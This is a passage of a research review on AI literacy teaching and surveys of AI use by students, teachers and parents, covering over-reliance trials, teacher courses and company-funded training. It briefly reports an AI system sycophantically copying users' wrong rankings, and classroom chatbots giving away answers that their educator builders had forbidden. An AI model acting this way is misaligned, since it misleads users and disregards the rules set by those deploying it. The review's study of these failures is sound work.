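A much shorter lesson had a less encouraging result. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. They randomly assigned some students to read a text explaining how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it well, with screenshots of real errors, and the others to read only the general introduction. The full text took students 4.3 minutes on average, and the introduction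 took 0.9 minutes.

The students then worked on eight maths puzzles written for younger pupils. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Students could accept the solution or reject it and choose another answer.

| Decision | Full text (19 students) | Introduction only (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 48.7% | 55.9% |
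| Rejected correct advice | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The difference in rejecting correct advice was statistically significant, but the difference in accepting wrong advice could easily be due to chance. Counting both kinds of error, the students who read the full text made the wrong decision on about 3.4 of the eight puzzles, compared with 3.0 for the others.

Some of the errors were easy to see. In one solution, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still accepted its answer. Many of them had probably read only the conclusion.

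The paper's title overstates its evidence. The study had so few students that the text could plausibly have cut the acceptance of wrong advice by as much as 27 percentage points, or raised it by as much as 13. Puppart and Aru also left out five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the full text, which should, if anything, have made the text look more effective. The study is good evidence that a short text doesn't reliably stop students from accepting wrong advice, but it can't rule out a modest benefit.

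### Why the two results differ

The French students spent two hours on the subject and practised the same kinds of decision that they later faced in the test. The Estonian students read advice on writing prompts but couldn't use it, because they saw only screenshots and couldn't ask ChatGPT anything.

The tasks also needed different skills. A student can spot a poor prompt by checking it against the problem sheet for missing information. Rejecting a wrong solution to a puzzle usually means following the reasoning or solving the puzzle independently. That takes more effort and some ability in maths, and a lesson about AI does little to increase either.

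The two studies also measured different things. Puppart and Aru counted how often students accepted false answers, while Clerc and colleagues mostly measured how students dealt with incomplete ones, so their workshop might have done no better on the Estonian puzzles. The Estonian group was also older and much smaller. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign students to one of the two lessons and give every student both kinds of task.

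The lesson's length can't be the whole explanation. Puppart and Aru mention two earlier experiments in which a short text, in one case a five-minute one, did reduce people's reliance on wrong AI advice. But most earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, and people may trust ChatGPT differently.

Another possibility is that the Estonian text taught general distrust. Puppart and Aru doubt this because distrustful students should also have accepted fewer wrong answers, but those who read the full text did accept slightly fewer. They accepted 56% of ChatGPT's solutions overall, compared with 68% for the other students, which is consistent with general distrust. Thinking for longer didn't solve the problem either, because students who took more time over a decision tended to reject more of the correct solutions as well as more of the wrong ones.

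Experiments in Germany also suggest that warnings can backfire. Participants sorted images of geometric shapes with the help of AI advice, which got worse as the experiment went on. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from TRR 318, the research centre that ran the study, reports that urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. People who are warned that some advice is wrong still have to work out which advice that is.

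To learn when to trust an AI, people may need to find out whether its earlier answers were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on repeated conversations with an adviser. Participants learned to rely more on good advisers than on bad ones only if they were told the correct answers. Without this feedback, a model that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Students rarely get such feedback on homework in time, because the teacher marks the essay days later and may never notice a book that the AI invented.

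Teaching has also had partial success against sycophancy. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested a lesson on AI literacy and prompting with people who did a ranking task with an AI system. After the lesson, the AI copied users' incorrect rankings less often, so its advice improved. But users' mistakes still influenced its answers, which made the users' final work worse. The researchers conclude that teaching may not be enough and that developers also need to change the systems.

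### Teacher training: confidence, knowledge and practice

A course can make teachers more confident, teach them more about AI or change what they do at work. A German course shows that gains in confidence and knowledge can differ widely. *Teacher training in the age of AI* (2026) evaluates this online certificate course, which ran for about four weeks and counted as 20 hours of training. Teachers attended a live introduction, studied subjects such as prompts, data protection and ethics, and then designed a lesson with AI or built an AI assistant.

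Before and after the course, 291 teachers took a 30-question test. Their average score rose from 13.2 to 15.1, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations, so they still got only about half the questions right. Among the 436 teachers who answered a separate questionnaire, ratings of how well prepared they felt to use AI in their teaching rose by 1.65 standard deviations, more than four times as much.

The test may understate what the teachers learned, because it covered subjects they hardly need, such as the use of AI to predict crime. After the course, teachers were more convinced that AI could support students, but also somewhat more likely to see it as a threat in schools. Still, the study had no comparison group, the teachers had volunteered, and nobody tested them again later. Some of the gain may have come from taking the same test twice.

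The teachers also said they used AI more for preparing lessons and for assessment or grading. These are only self-reports, and more use isn't always better.

The European project AI4T (Artificial Intelligence for and by Teachers) had a stronger design. The *Comparative European Evaluation Report* (Paris, Labetoulle and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in France, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and Slovenia during the 2022–23 school year, mainly for maths and language teachers of students aged 15 to 17. In every country except Luxembourg, a random half of the schools got the training first. Teachers took an online course and attended further sessions, which differed between countries. In total, 738 teachers, 204 school leaders and 7,551 students completed the project's questionnaires (AI4T, 2024).

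The training significantly improved teachers' knowledge of AI but had little effect on how much they used it and generally none on their opinions of it, according to results AI4T presented in May 2024. Teachers were very satisfied with the training but wanted more practical work and had limited access to AI tools. The German teachers reported a much larger change in use, perhaps because their course required them to make something with AI. The lack of a comparison group in the German study may also explain the difference.

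Part of the trial is now dated. The French launch event was on 17 November 2022, about two weeks before ChatGPT's release, and most teachers today would already know about chatbots without taking a course. The conclusion that teachers may be satisfied and better informed but still change little in their work will probably hold for longer.

In *Fostering AI literacy in education*, Niewint-Gori, Storai and Mori (2026) report that trained Italian teachers knew more about AI, were better at distinguishing AI tools from other software and felt less anxious. But of the 275 teachers who started, the analysis includes only the 110 whose students had also filled in a questionnaire. Although schools were randomly assigned to the training, excluding the other teachers may have made the trained and untrained groups less comparable.

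### What trained educators built

The most detailed evidence on practice comes from university and college staff. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed 87 educators who took an online course designed to take about four hours a week for nine weeks. As an assignment, the educators built chatbots for their own work by writing instructions in plain language. The study examined 214 of these chatbots and more than 17,000 messages over a year and a half.

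All the educators who wrote their own instructions told the chatbot what to do, but fewer told it what not to do. They told it to hold back direct answers in only 33% of these sets of instructions and dealt with hallucination in only 10%. Educators repeatedly tested and improved only 14% of the chatbots and did no real testing of 19%.

The builders were much better at anticipating cooperative users than difficult ones. For the 36 chatbots that reached students or staff, they had already tested 91% of the ordinary kinds of use that came up later. But they had tested only 6 of the 23 cases in which users tried to get answers, have the chatbot write their work or get round its rules.

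In 38% of the failures that users met, the chatbot gave away the answer. In 92% of those cases, the educator had told it not to. Such an instruction is a good start, but teachers also need to test it by posing as a student who wants the answer.

The results don't show what the course changed, because Xiao and colleagues had no earlier chatbots or untrained group for comparison. Chatbots that their builders had tested more did not fail less often, although a sample of 36 is small for finding such a link. The builders may have repeated easy tests instead of trying difficult ones.

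Better trials are planned. *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* is the registered plan for a randomised trial of an eight-week course for school teachers, which includes lessons on overseeing AI. The trial is scheduled for March to June 2026. *Gen AI Platform for Teachers*, another registered trial, is designed to record what teachers use AI for and how much they revise its output. *Teaching with AI*, planned by the American research institute AIR, is closest to what schools need because it will measure effects on both teachers and their students.

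### The large average effect in schools

The average gain for school students looks impressive. *The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026), a meta-analysis of 57 results from 16 articles, found an average gain of 0.89 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 81st. *Meta-analysis on effects of artificial intelligence education in K-12 South Korean classrooms*, which combined 64 studies from 2019 to 2023, found almost the same average, 0.90.

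Gains this large are rare in education, and we have several reasons to doubt that students' use of AI changed as much. One is that an average can combine self-ratings with test scores, which are almost unrelated. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies that had used both and found a correlation of only 0.055. A course can therefore raise the average by making students feel more knowledgeable, even if they can't do anything new.

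Tests written for a course also tend to show larger gains than general tests. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), adults in an American robotics programme improved significantly on the quizzes after each unit, but not on general tests of AI literacy. The groups were small, with 13 trainees in the first, so a modest gain on the general tests could have gone undetected. But a school that looked only at the unit quizzes would have judged the course much more favourably.

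Students usually do best on a test right after the lesson, and a pooled figure doesn't show how much they remember months later. Studies with disappointing results may also remain unpublished. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* examined 67 meta-analyses of whether AI tools help people learn and found strong signs of severe publication bias. That is a reason to check for the same problem in research on AI literacy lessons, though it doesn't prove the problem exists there.

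The 2026 meta-analysis found no significant differences by school level, year or type of publication, and concludes that the lessons work consistently in different settings. But it covered only 16 articles, so it could easily have missed real differences. The average effect is fair evidence that students score higher after being taught about AI, but it is little evidence of whether they will check a chatbot's answers at home.

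### Parents and families

There is little evidence on teaching parents AI literacy. The best-known work is a 2022 study by Stefania Druga and colleagues of 16 parents and 18 children aged 5 to 11. Over five weeks, the families did AI activities together at home, such as trying out image recognition and voice assistants. The researchers described how the parents helped their children learn.

A small study like this can show which activities families are able to do and enjoy. It wasn't designed to test whether parents later make better decisions, for example about whether to approve a child's chatbot account. It also predates ChatGPT, so a family that learned how a voice assistant misunderstands questions would still have to learn why a chatbot cites books that don't exist.

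Parents could use an exercise from the French workshop at home. Parent and child write a question about the homework, predict whether the chatbot's answer will be useful, and improve the question if it isn't. This costs nothing and the parent needs no expertise, but the evidence for it comes from a classroom with a trained facilitator.

### Teaching people what not to type

None of these trials measured whether people became more careful with personal data. Clerc and colleagues told students not to enter any, but they didn't have the conversations, so they couldn't check whether students complied. The German course and AI4T both covered data protection or legal questions, but their evaluations relied on tests and questionnaires.

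The course in Xiao's study covered privacy, yet only about 3 of the 187 sets of chatbot instructions that educators wrote themselves mentioned confidentiality. This is weak evidence that covering privacy in a course isn't enough to make people think of it when they build something. It doesn't show that these educators were careless with data, since a chatbot that explains a course timetable, for example, may not need a confidentiality rule.

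A trial could compare trained and untrained teachers on the prompt-writing test based on Daniel's report, then repeat the test a few months later. If the pupil were invented, the researchers could read every prompt without exposing anyone's personal information.

### Which features of teaching have support

Most courses combine explanation, practice and warnings, so a good result rarely shows which part was responsible. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) is more helpful because it compared interactive simulations with static material that taught adults similar content. Both improved their knowledge, and which worked better depended on the topic.

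| Feature | What the evidence shows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Practise judging and improving prompts and replies | More follow-up questions and slightly better work two days later in France | Promising; one quasi-experiment |
| Explain how a language model works | Part of the French workshop, but no clear benefit from the short Estonian text | Separate effect unknown |
| Warn students that AI makes mistakes | Students rejected more correct advice in Estonia; no benefit in the German experiments | Weak on its own |
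| Tell people which AI answers were right | People adjusted their reliance only when they had this feedback | Promising; not yet tested as a school lesson |
| Use interactive material | Better than static material on some topics | Mixed |
| Test a classroom chatbot as a difficult student would | Educators missed most of these uses | Inferred |
| Teach for longer, or repeat the lesson | No direct comparison | Guess |
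| Practise leaving personal details out of prompts | No trial measured it | Guess |

A teacher could combine the two most promising features in one lesson. The class gets eight chatbot answers, some right and some wrong, on a topic it has already studied. Students decide which to accept and write down why, and then the teacher reveals which were right. The set needs to include right answers because students who see only errors can get full marks by rejecting everything. If the teacher counts both wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, students can find out whether they trust the chatbot too much or too little.

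## What surveys report about use, training and guidance

Most American teenagers use AI for schoolwork, and most American teachers have used it for their work, but fewer than half of those teachers say their school offers any training in it. The most reliable figures come from probability samples, in which people are invited at random. Open online polls are weaker evidence because people who already like AI may be more likely to answer them.

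### What students use AI for

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a probability survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. In September and October 2025, the center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, along with one parent of each. Of the teenagers, 54% had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork. Some 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% did some and 23% did a little. The most common uses were researching a topic (48%), solving maths problems (43%) and editing their own writing (35%).

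In households with an income below $30,000, 20% of teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot, compared with 7% in households with an income of $75,000 or more. Poorer students may have fewer adults with time to help them, or no money for a tutor, but the survey can't show whether these are the reasons.

In a later survey, 70% of teenagers said they used AI for schoolwork. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned 1,017 teenagers in April and May 2026 for Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026). Part of the increase from Pew's 54% is due to a broader definition of AI, because Pew asked only about chatbots, while Common Sense Media also counted tools such as the writing assistant Grammarly.

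RAND, a US research institute, gives better evidence of growth because it measured the same thing twice. The share of students aged 12 to 29 using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December, according to eSchool News (2026). MeriTalk reports that 1,214 people took part and that middle and high school students drove the increase.

Common Sense Media also asked the teenagers who use AI for schoolwork how they use it, and they could pick several answers. Many used it for ideas on how to start (45%), to check a finished answer (43%) or to get feedback on their own answer (40%). Some got an answer from AI and then improved it (35%), reworded it to sound like themselves (31%) or used it unchanged (25%). That last group is about one in six of all teenagers.

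Of the same AI users, 68% used general tools such as ChatGPT and only 14% used a tutor such as Khanmigo. For most students, then, the results for ordinary chatbots matter more than those for the purpose-built tutors that did better in experiments.

### What teachers use AI for

Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a probability survey of 545 American school teachers in April and May 2026, found that 62% had used AI for their work. Of these, 69% had used it to make quizzes, study guides or other materials, and 52% had used it to plan lessons. Only 15% had used it to grade work or write feedback.

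Another 41% had used it to communicate with parents or write reports. These are the tasks most likely to involve details about a named pupil, such as Daniel's epilepsy. Only 44% of all the teachers said their school provided AI software for staff, so at least 18% must have used AI although their school provided none. Many of them probably used consumer accounts, which protect pupils' data less well.

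AI was much less common during lessons. Of the teachers, 74% didn't use it while teaching in a typical week, and 56% said their students never used it in the classroom. The second figure is partly due to many of them teaching young children, but it also suggests that students do most of their AI work at home, where teachers can't see how they do it.

### The OECD's survey and the "three in four" figure

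The OECD's Teaching and Learning International Survey, known as TALIS, is the largest international survey of teachers. Its latest round, in 2024, mainly covered teachers of lower secondary students, who are roughly 11 to 15 years old. *Teaching for today's world* reports that about one in three teachers in OECD countries had used AI in the previous year. The share was around 75% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates and below 20% in France and Japan. Among teachers who used AI, 68% used it to learn about a topic or summarise it, 64% to plan lessons and 26% for marking.

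On average across countries, 36% of teachers use AI, according to the OECD's note on France. *Using Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, gives 41%, but the OECD's figure is safer to quote because the OECD ran the survey. The blog post also reports that 38% of teachers had covered AI in their professional training in the past year. In a separate question, 29% said they needed more training in AI, a higher share than for any other topic (OECD, 2025).

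The best-known TALIS figure, that three in four teachers lack the knowledge or skills to teach with AI, covers only teachers who had not used AI in the previous 12 months. The OECD's chapter words it as if it applied to all teachers, but the note on France makes clear who was counted. These non-users were about 64% of the total, so those who said they lacked the knowledge or skills were roughly 48% of all teachers. Teachers who do use AI may lack knowledge too, but this figure doesn't include them.

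Education International notes a strong link between training and AI use among teachers, and takes it as a sign that they aren't using AI without guidance. The link doesn't establish this, because teachers who already use AI may be the ones who sign up for courses, and a course may not cover the tool they use at home.

TALIS is also old for this subject. Teachers answered it in 2024, and the American surveys suggest that both AI use and training have grown since then.

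### How much training teachers have had

More teachers in the United States are receiving training in AI. Heubeck (2026), in *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?*, reports surveys by the research centre of Education Week, a news publication for schools. The share of teachers with no AI training fell from almost 60% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and 42% in early 2026. But only 22% had attended several sessions and 9% had ongoing training, so about a quarter had presumably attended just one session.

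Ipsos found that 44% of teachers worked in schools that offered training, while Heubeck's figures imply that 58% had received some. Both figures can be right, because teachers can take a course that their school doesn't offer.

Poorer districts have been slower to introduce AI training for teachers. Education Week (2025) reports a RAND study in which nearly 67% of low-poverty districts had introduced it, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts. If districts kept to their plans, RAND expected nearly all low-poverty districts and about 60% of high-poverty districts to have done so by autumn 2025. That would still leave a large gap, which is a particular concern because the heaviest student users live in poorer homes.

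Much of the training covers only ways to save time. Anthony Salutari, a high school principal in Connecticut, told Heubeck that his school had begun with planning lessons, scheduling and emails to parents, and had found it harder to move on to teaching and learning. In a survey of 651 teachers in February and March 2026, 13% were not at all eager to learn more about using AI in their teaching, and 24% only slightly. A reluctant teacher may still be AI literate, but think the tools don't suit the class.

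### The Morning Consult poll for IBM

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,019 American educators and 1,029 parents of schoolchildren online in July 2026 for *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026). Among the educators, 83% felt prepared to teach AI literacy. Only 20% of the parents said they had clear guidance about how schools teach it, and 77% thought parents should have a say in how AI is used in their child's classroom.

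IBM, which commissioned the poll, sells AI systems and benefits if schools treat AI as a subject every child needs. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and some of them go against IBM's interest. Only 17% of the parents wanted AI literacy to be a required part of the curriculum, and 28% thought AI didn't belong in schools at present.

The sponsor's interest is not the only reason to be cautious about the 83%. Only 626 of the 1,019 educators were classroom teachers. The rest included school leaders and curriculum specialists, who may feel better prepared. The method note includes a margin of error but no description of how Morning Consult recruited participants. Only 24% of the educators regarded teaching AI literacy as a formal expectation of their role, so many who felt prepared may never have had to do it.

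Heubeck's figures give more reason to doubt the 83%. If 83% of teachers feel prepared and 42% have had no training, at least a quarter must feel prepared without any training. This is only a rough estimate because the two surveys covered different people. Some of those teachers may have taught themselves well, but in Taiwan teachers' self-ratings barely matched their test scores.

The 77% figure is easier to believe, partly because 75% of the educators agreed. Respondents could also support the statement without giving anything up. The poll didn't show whether parents want a vote on which tools a school buys, a right to refuse for their own child, or just a letter before term starts.

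### What parents know and what schools tell them

Many parents don't know whether their child uses a chatbot. In the Pew survey, 64% of teenagers said they used one, but only 51% of parents thought their teenager did, and another 28% weren't sure. Of the parents, 54% had talked with their teenager about chatbots and 42% never had.

Only 18% of parents would accept their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, while 12% of teenagers said they had done so. Those teenagers could all have parents who accept it, but since so many parents are unsure about their teenagers' chatbot use in general, some probably don't know.

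Schools do little to inform parents about AI. The newsletter psychoftech describes a survey in which 55% of parents were unsure what their child's school allowed. When Morning Consult asked parents where they get information about AI in education, 52% named social media and 41% named friends or family. Only 20% named their school or district, about the same as the 21% who named technology companies.

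Even parents with clear guidance may know nothing about how their child's data is handled. Morning Consult's figure concerns how schools teach AI literacy, and a parent could understand that well without knowing which company stores the child's conversations. Pew asked parents about their teenager's use, their conversations at home and the uses they would accept, but not about what the school had told them. A survey that asked parents to name the tool, the company behind it and the type of account would be more useful. Schools could ask the same questions in their own parent questionnaires to find out whether the consent form had informed parents.

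In the Morning Consult poll, 65% of parents had used AI tools themselves. That figure includes use at work or for fun, so it doesn't show how many use AI to help with homework or to deal with the school.

### The rules teachers and students work under

Most US states have published guidance on AI in schools, but it often doesn't reach the classroom in a form people recognise. Gallup, a US polling company, and the Walton Family Foundation surveyed 2,069 public school teachers from a probability-based panel in February and March 2026. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* counts written policies and official guidance as formal, and conversations or shared habits as informal.

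| Who answered | What they said about rules or guidance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US teachers, Ash and Senseman | Formal guidance on at least one of ten tasks | 18% |
| | Only informal guidance | 48% |
| | No guidance | 34% |
| US teachers, Ipsos | School has a formal policy on students' use | 33% |
| | School has a formal policy on teachers' use | 23% |
| | School gives no guidance, or the teacher is unsure what it is | 52% |
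| US teenagers, Common Sense Media | School allows AI, and they understand the rules | 33% |
| | They don't know or understand the rules | 35% |
| | School bans AI | 23% |
| | School doesn't seem to have rules | 9% |

In the Gallup survey, 58% of teachers had no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback, where mistakes would matter most. Among those who had some, 54% said it neither encouraged nor discouraged the practice. Most teachers therefore have to decide on their own whether to use AI for this work.

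Rules for students typically sort assignments by how much AI the teacher accepts, which may be none, AI for certain steps such as brainstorming or proofreading, or AI throughout. Under a disclosure rule, students also say which tool they used and what for. For the Roman essay, the student might write: "I used ChatGPT to suggest causes and check my spelling. I chose the argument, wrote the text and looked up both books."

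A teacher learns far more from a note like that than from a yes or no. A student who asked for feedback on a finished draft and one who reworded a chatbot's answer have both used AI, but only the first has practised writing the essay. Some teachers also ask for the prompts, which students can paste into the document instead of sharing a link to the chat.

Students have little reason to disclose permitted AI use if doing so lowers their mark. Teachers can help by stating in advance which uses carry no penalty. Consistent rules across classes also help. In the Common Sense Media survey, 28% of teenagers said the rules varied a lot from teacher to teacher, so a student may need to disclose AI help in history but not in science.

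Schools are less likely to have a formal AI policy for staff than for students, so a teacher who drafts a student's report with AI may have no rule on whether to tell the parents. It seems unfair to require students to disclose their AI use but not the teachers who mark their work.

Of the teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 44% had been blocked from using it on a school network or device, and 59% of those had used a personal device instead. Blocking AI may still be sensible during lessons, but it can also move a student from an account the school supervises to one it doesn't know about.

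Many students want more help with AI than a list of rules. Education Week (2026) reports that Common Sense Media and Britebound, a careers non-profit that surveyed 3,000 students, both concluded that teenagers lack the guidance they need to use AI responsibly. In the Common Sense Media survey, 44% said a teacher had discussed when they should and shouldn't use AI, but only 26% said a teacher had discussed how to tell whether its information is accurate.

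The training in Charleston, South Carolina, addressed that second subject. Gecker and Bynum report that educators filled a high school auditorium before the new school year to talk about bringing AI into lessons, and that the faulty map gave them a way to show students AI's flaws. A district could test whether such a session worked by asking students a few months later whether any teacher had discussed checking AI answers, and then giving them one to check.

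### Singapore's national programme

Singapore's education ministry has gone beyond issuing guidance and supplies AI tools through the Student Learning Space, a national platform for schools. According to the OECD's chapter, one tool comments on short written answers, and another recommends material based on a student's earlier work. A third, the Learning Assistant, guides students with questions. Teachers can read these conversations and can limit the number of exchanges to discourage over-reliance. The ministry also wants students to learn how AI works and what its benefits and risks are.

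Singapore's teachers report far more AI training and use than average. In the 2024 survey, 76% had covered AI in recent training, twice the OECD average, and 75% had used it. Chan reports in *Three-quarters of Singapore teachers use AI, more than double overseas peers* that 82% thought AI helped them write or improve lesson plans and 74% thought it could automate administrative work. France is near the other extreme, with 9% trained in AI and 14% using it.

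These results show that a government can get tools and training to most of its teachers. They don't show that students learn more or that teachers judge AI better, because the survey collected only teachers' own accounts. Singapore and France also differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that training caused the higher use.

With a national platform, the ministry can set limits and data rules once, so parents don't have to compare the terms of several companies.

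### Training paid for by AI companies

The largest American example is the National Academy for AI Instruction, which the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with 1.8 million members, announced in July 2025. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are paying for it, and Chalkbeat's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025) puts the partnership at $23 million. OpenAI is contributing $10 million over five years, with $8 million in cash and $2 million in in-kind support, such as computing access and engineering help.

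The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers, about one in ten in the country, by 2030. Its funding works out at less than $60 per teacher, which can't pay for many hours of in-person teaching. Online sessions are cheaper, and *National Academy for AI Instruction*, the academy's page on the union's teaching-materials website, Share My Lesson, offers members free webinars whose content they can apply in class.

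According to Education Week (2026), teachers run the training with limited support from the developers, and the aim is to use AI to improve instruction. That goes beyond the time-saving tips that Heubeck describes. The main objection is about who pays for the training, as the title of Route Fifty's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech’s bottom line?* (2025) suggests. A teacher who learns on one company's chatbot is likely to keep using it and may introduce it to a hundred students a year, which is worth a lot to the company.

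The union replies that teachers will use AI anyway and should be the ones to shape how. Education International reports that at the launch, the union's president, Randi Weingarten, spoke of setting "commonsense guardrails" and putting "teachers in the driver's seat". Share My Lesson's *In the AI Revolution, Who Gets to Lead the Nation’s Classrooms?* also argues for training led by teachers, with a focus on safe and ethical learning.

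The union can also point to Weingarten's call in May 2026 for a ban on AI tools for elementary school students, reported by K-12 Dive. In September, the union, its New York affiliate and Microsoft announced a safety and privacy standard for schools. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *AFT, UFT and Microsoft Announce 'National AI Safety & Privacy Standard'* (2026), the standard followed months of negotiation and creates "legally enforceable protections".

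World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objects to the standard because the union signed it with Microsoft, which funds the union's academy. The site is a political opponent of the union's leadership, but it is right about the funding. A union that depends on a company's money for its training programme may find it harder to enforce an agreement against that company.

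The union's call for a ban is good evidence that its funders don't dictate its policy, since a ban would lose them young users. It is weaker evidence that they don't influence the courses, because training can favour a sponsor without anyone intending it. Trainers need a tool for their examples and will naturally choose one that comes free. Teachers can judge a session by whether it shows the sponsor's own tool making mistakes, covers tasks for which AI is a poor choice, and explains what the company does with pupils' data. If every exercise ends with a successful prompt in the same chatbot, the session is closer to a product demonstration.

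### What the surveys cannot show

None of these surveys tests whether people can use AI well. The OECD warns that TALIS relies solely on teachers' self-reports, and the American surveys have the same limit. In the Pew survey, 26% of teenagers were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, but some of them may have meant only that they can get answers, not that they can check whether the answers are right.

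Surveys also can't show how AI affects learning. In RAND's surveys, the share of middle school students who worried that AI was harming their critical thinking rose from 48% in February 2025 to 68% in December. Heather Schwartz of RAND told Education Week (2026) that this belief doesn't prove that AI is doing harm. A belief that AI helps isn't proof either. Two-thirds of the AI users in the Common Sense Media survey said AI helped them understand their schoolwork, but students in experiments have often believed this even when their test scores didn't improve.

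Survey figures on cheating are especially weak. In the Pew survey, 59% of teenagers thought students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. This figure measures what teenagers believe about other students, and one well-known case could convince a whole year group that cheating is common. Students' answers about their own AI use are also hard to interpret, since a student who used an AI answer unchanged may have had the teacher's permission.

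Pew's survey has a response rate of 1.2%, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Pew weights the answers to match the population, but weighting can't fully correct for differences nobody measured, such as how interested a family is in technology. The published margin of 3.3 percentage points covers only random sampling error, so a gap of two or three points between groups is weak evidence of a real difference.

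Surveys are more informative when they ask about something researchers have checked independently. Ipsos asked teachers about software that detects AI-written text, and 36% called it reliable, 21% unreliable, and 42% had never used it. Of those who had used it, about half relied on it at least a little to decide whether work was a student's own. Of all the teachers, 64% wanted their school or district to provide the software free. Because error rates differ so much between detectors, a school that provides one should also tell teachers its error rate.
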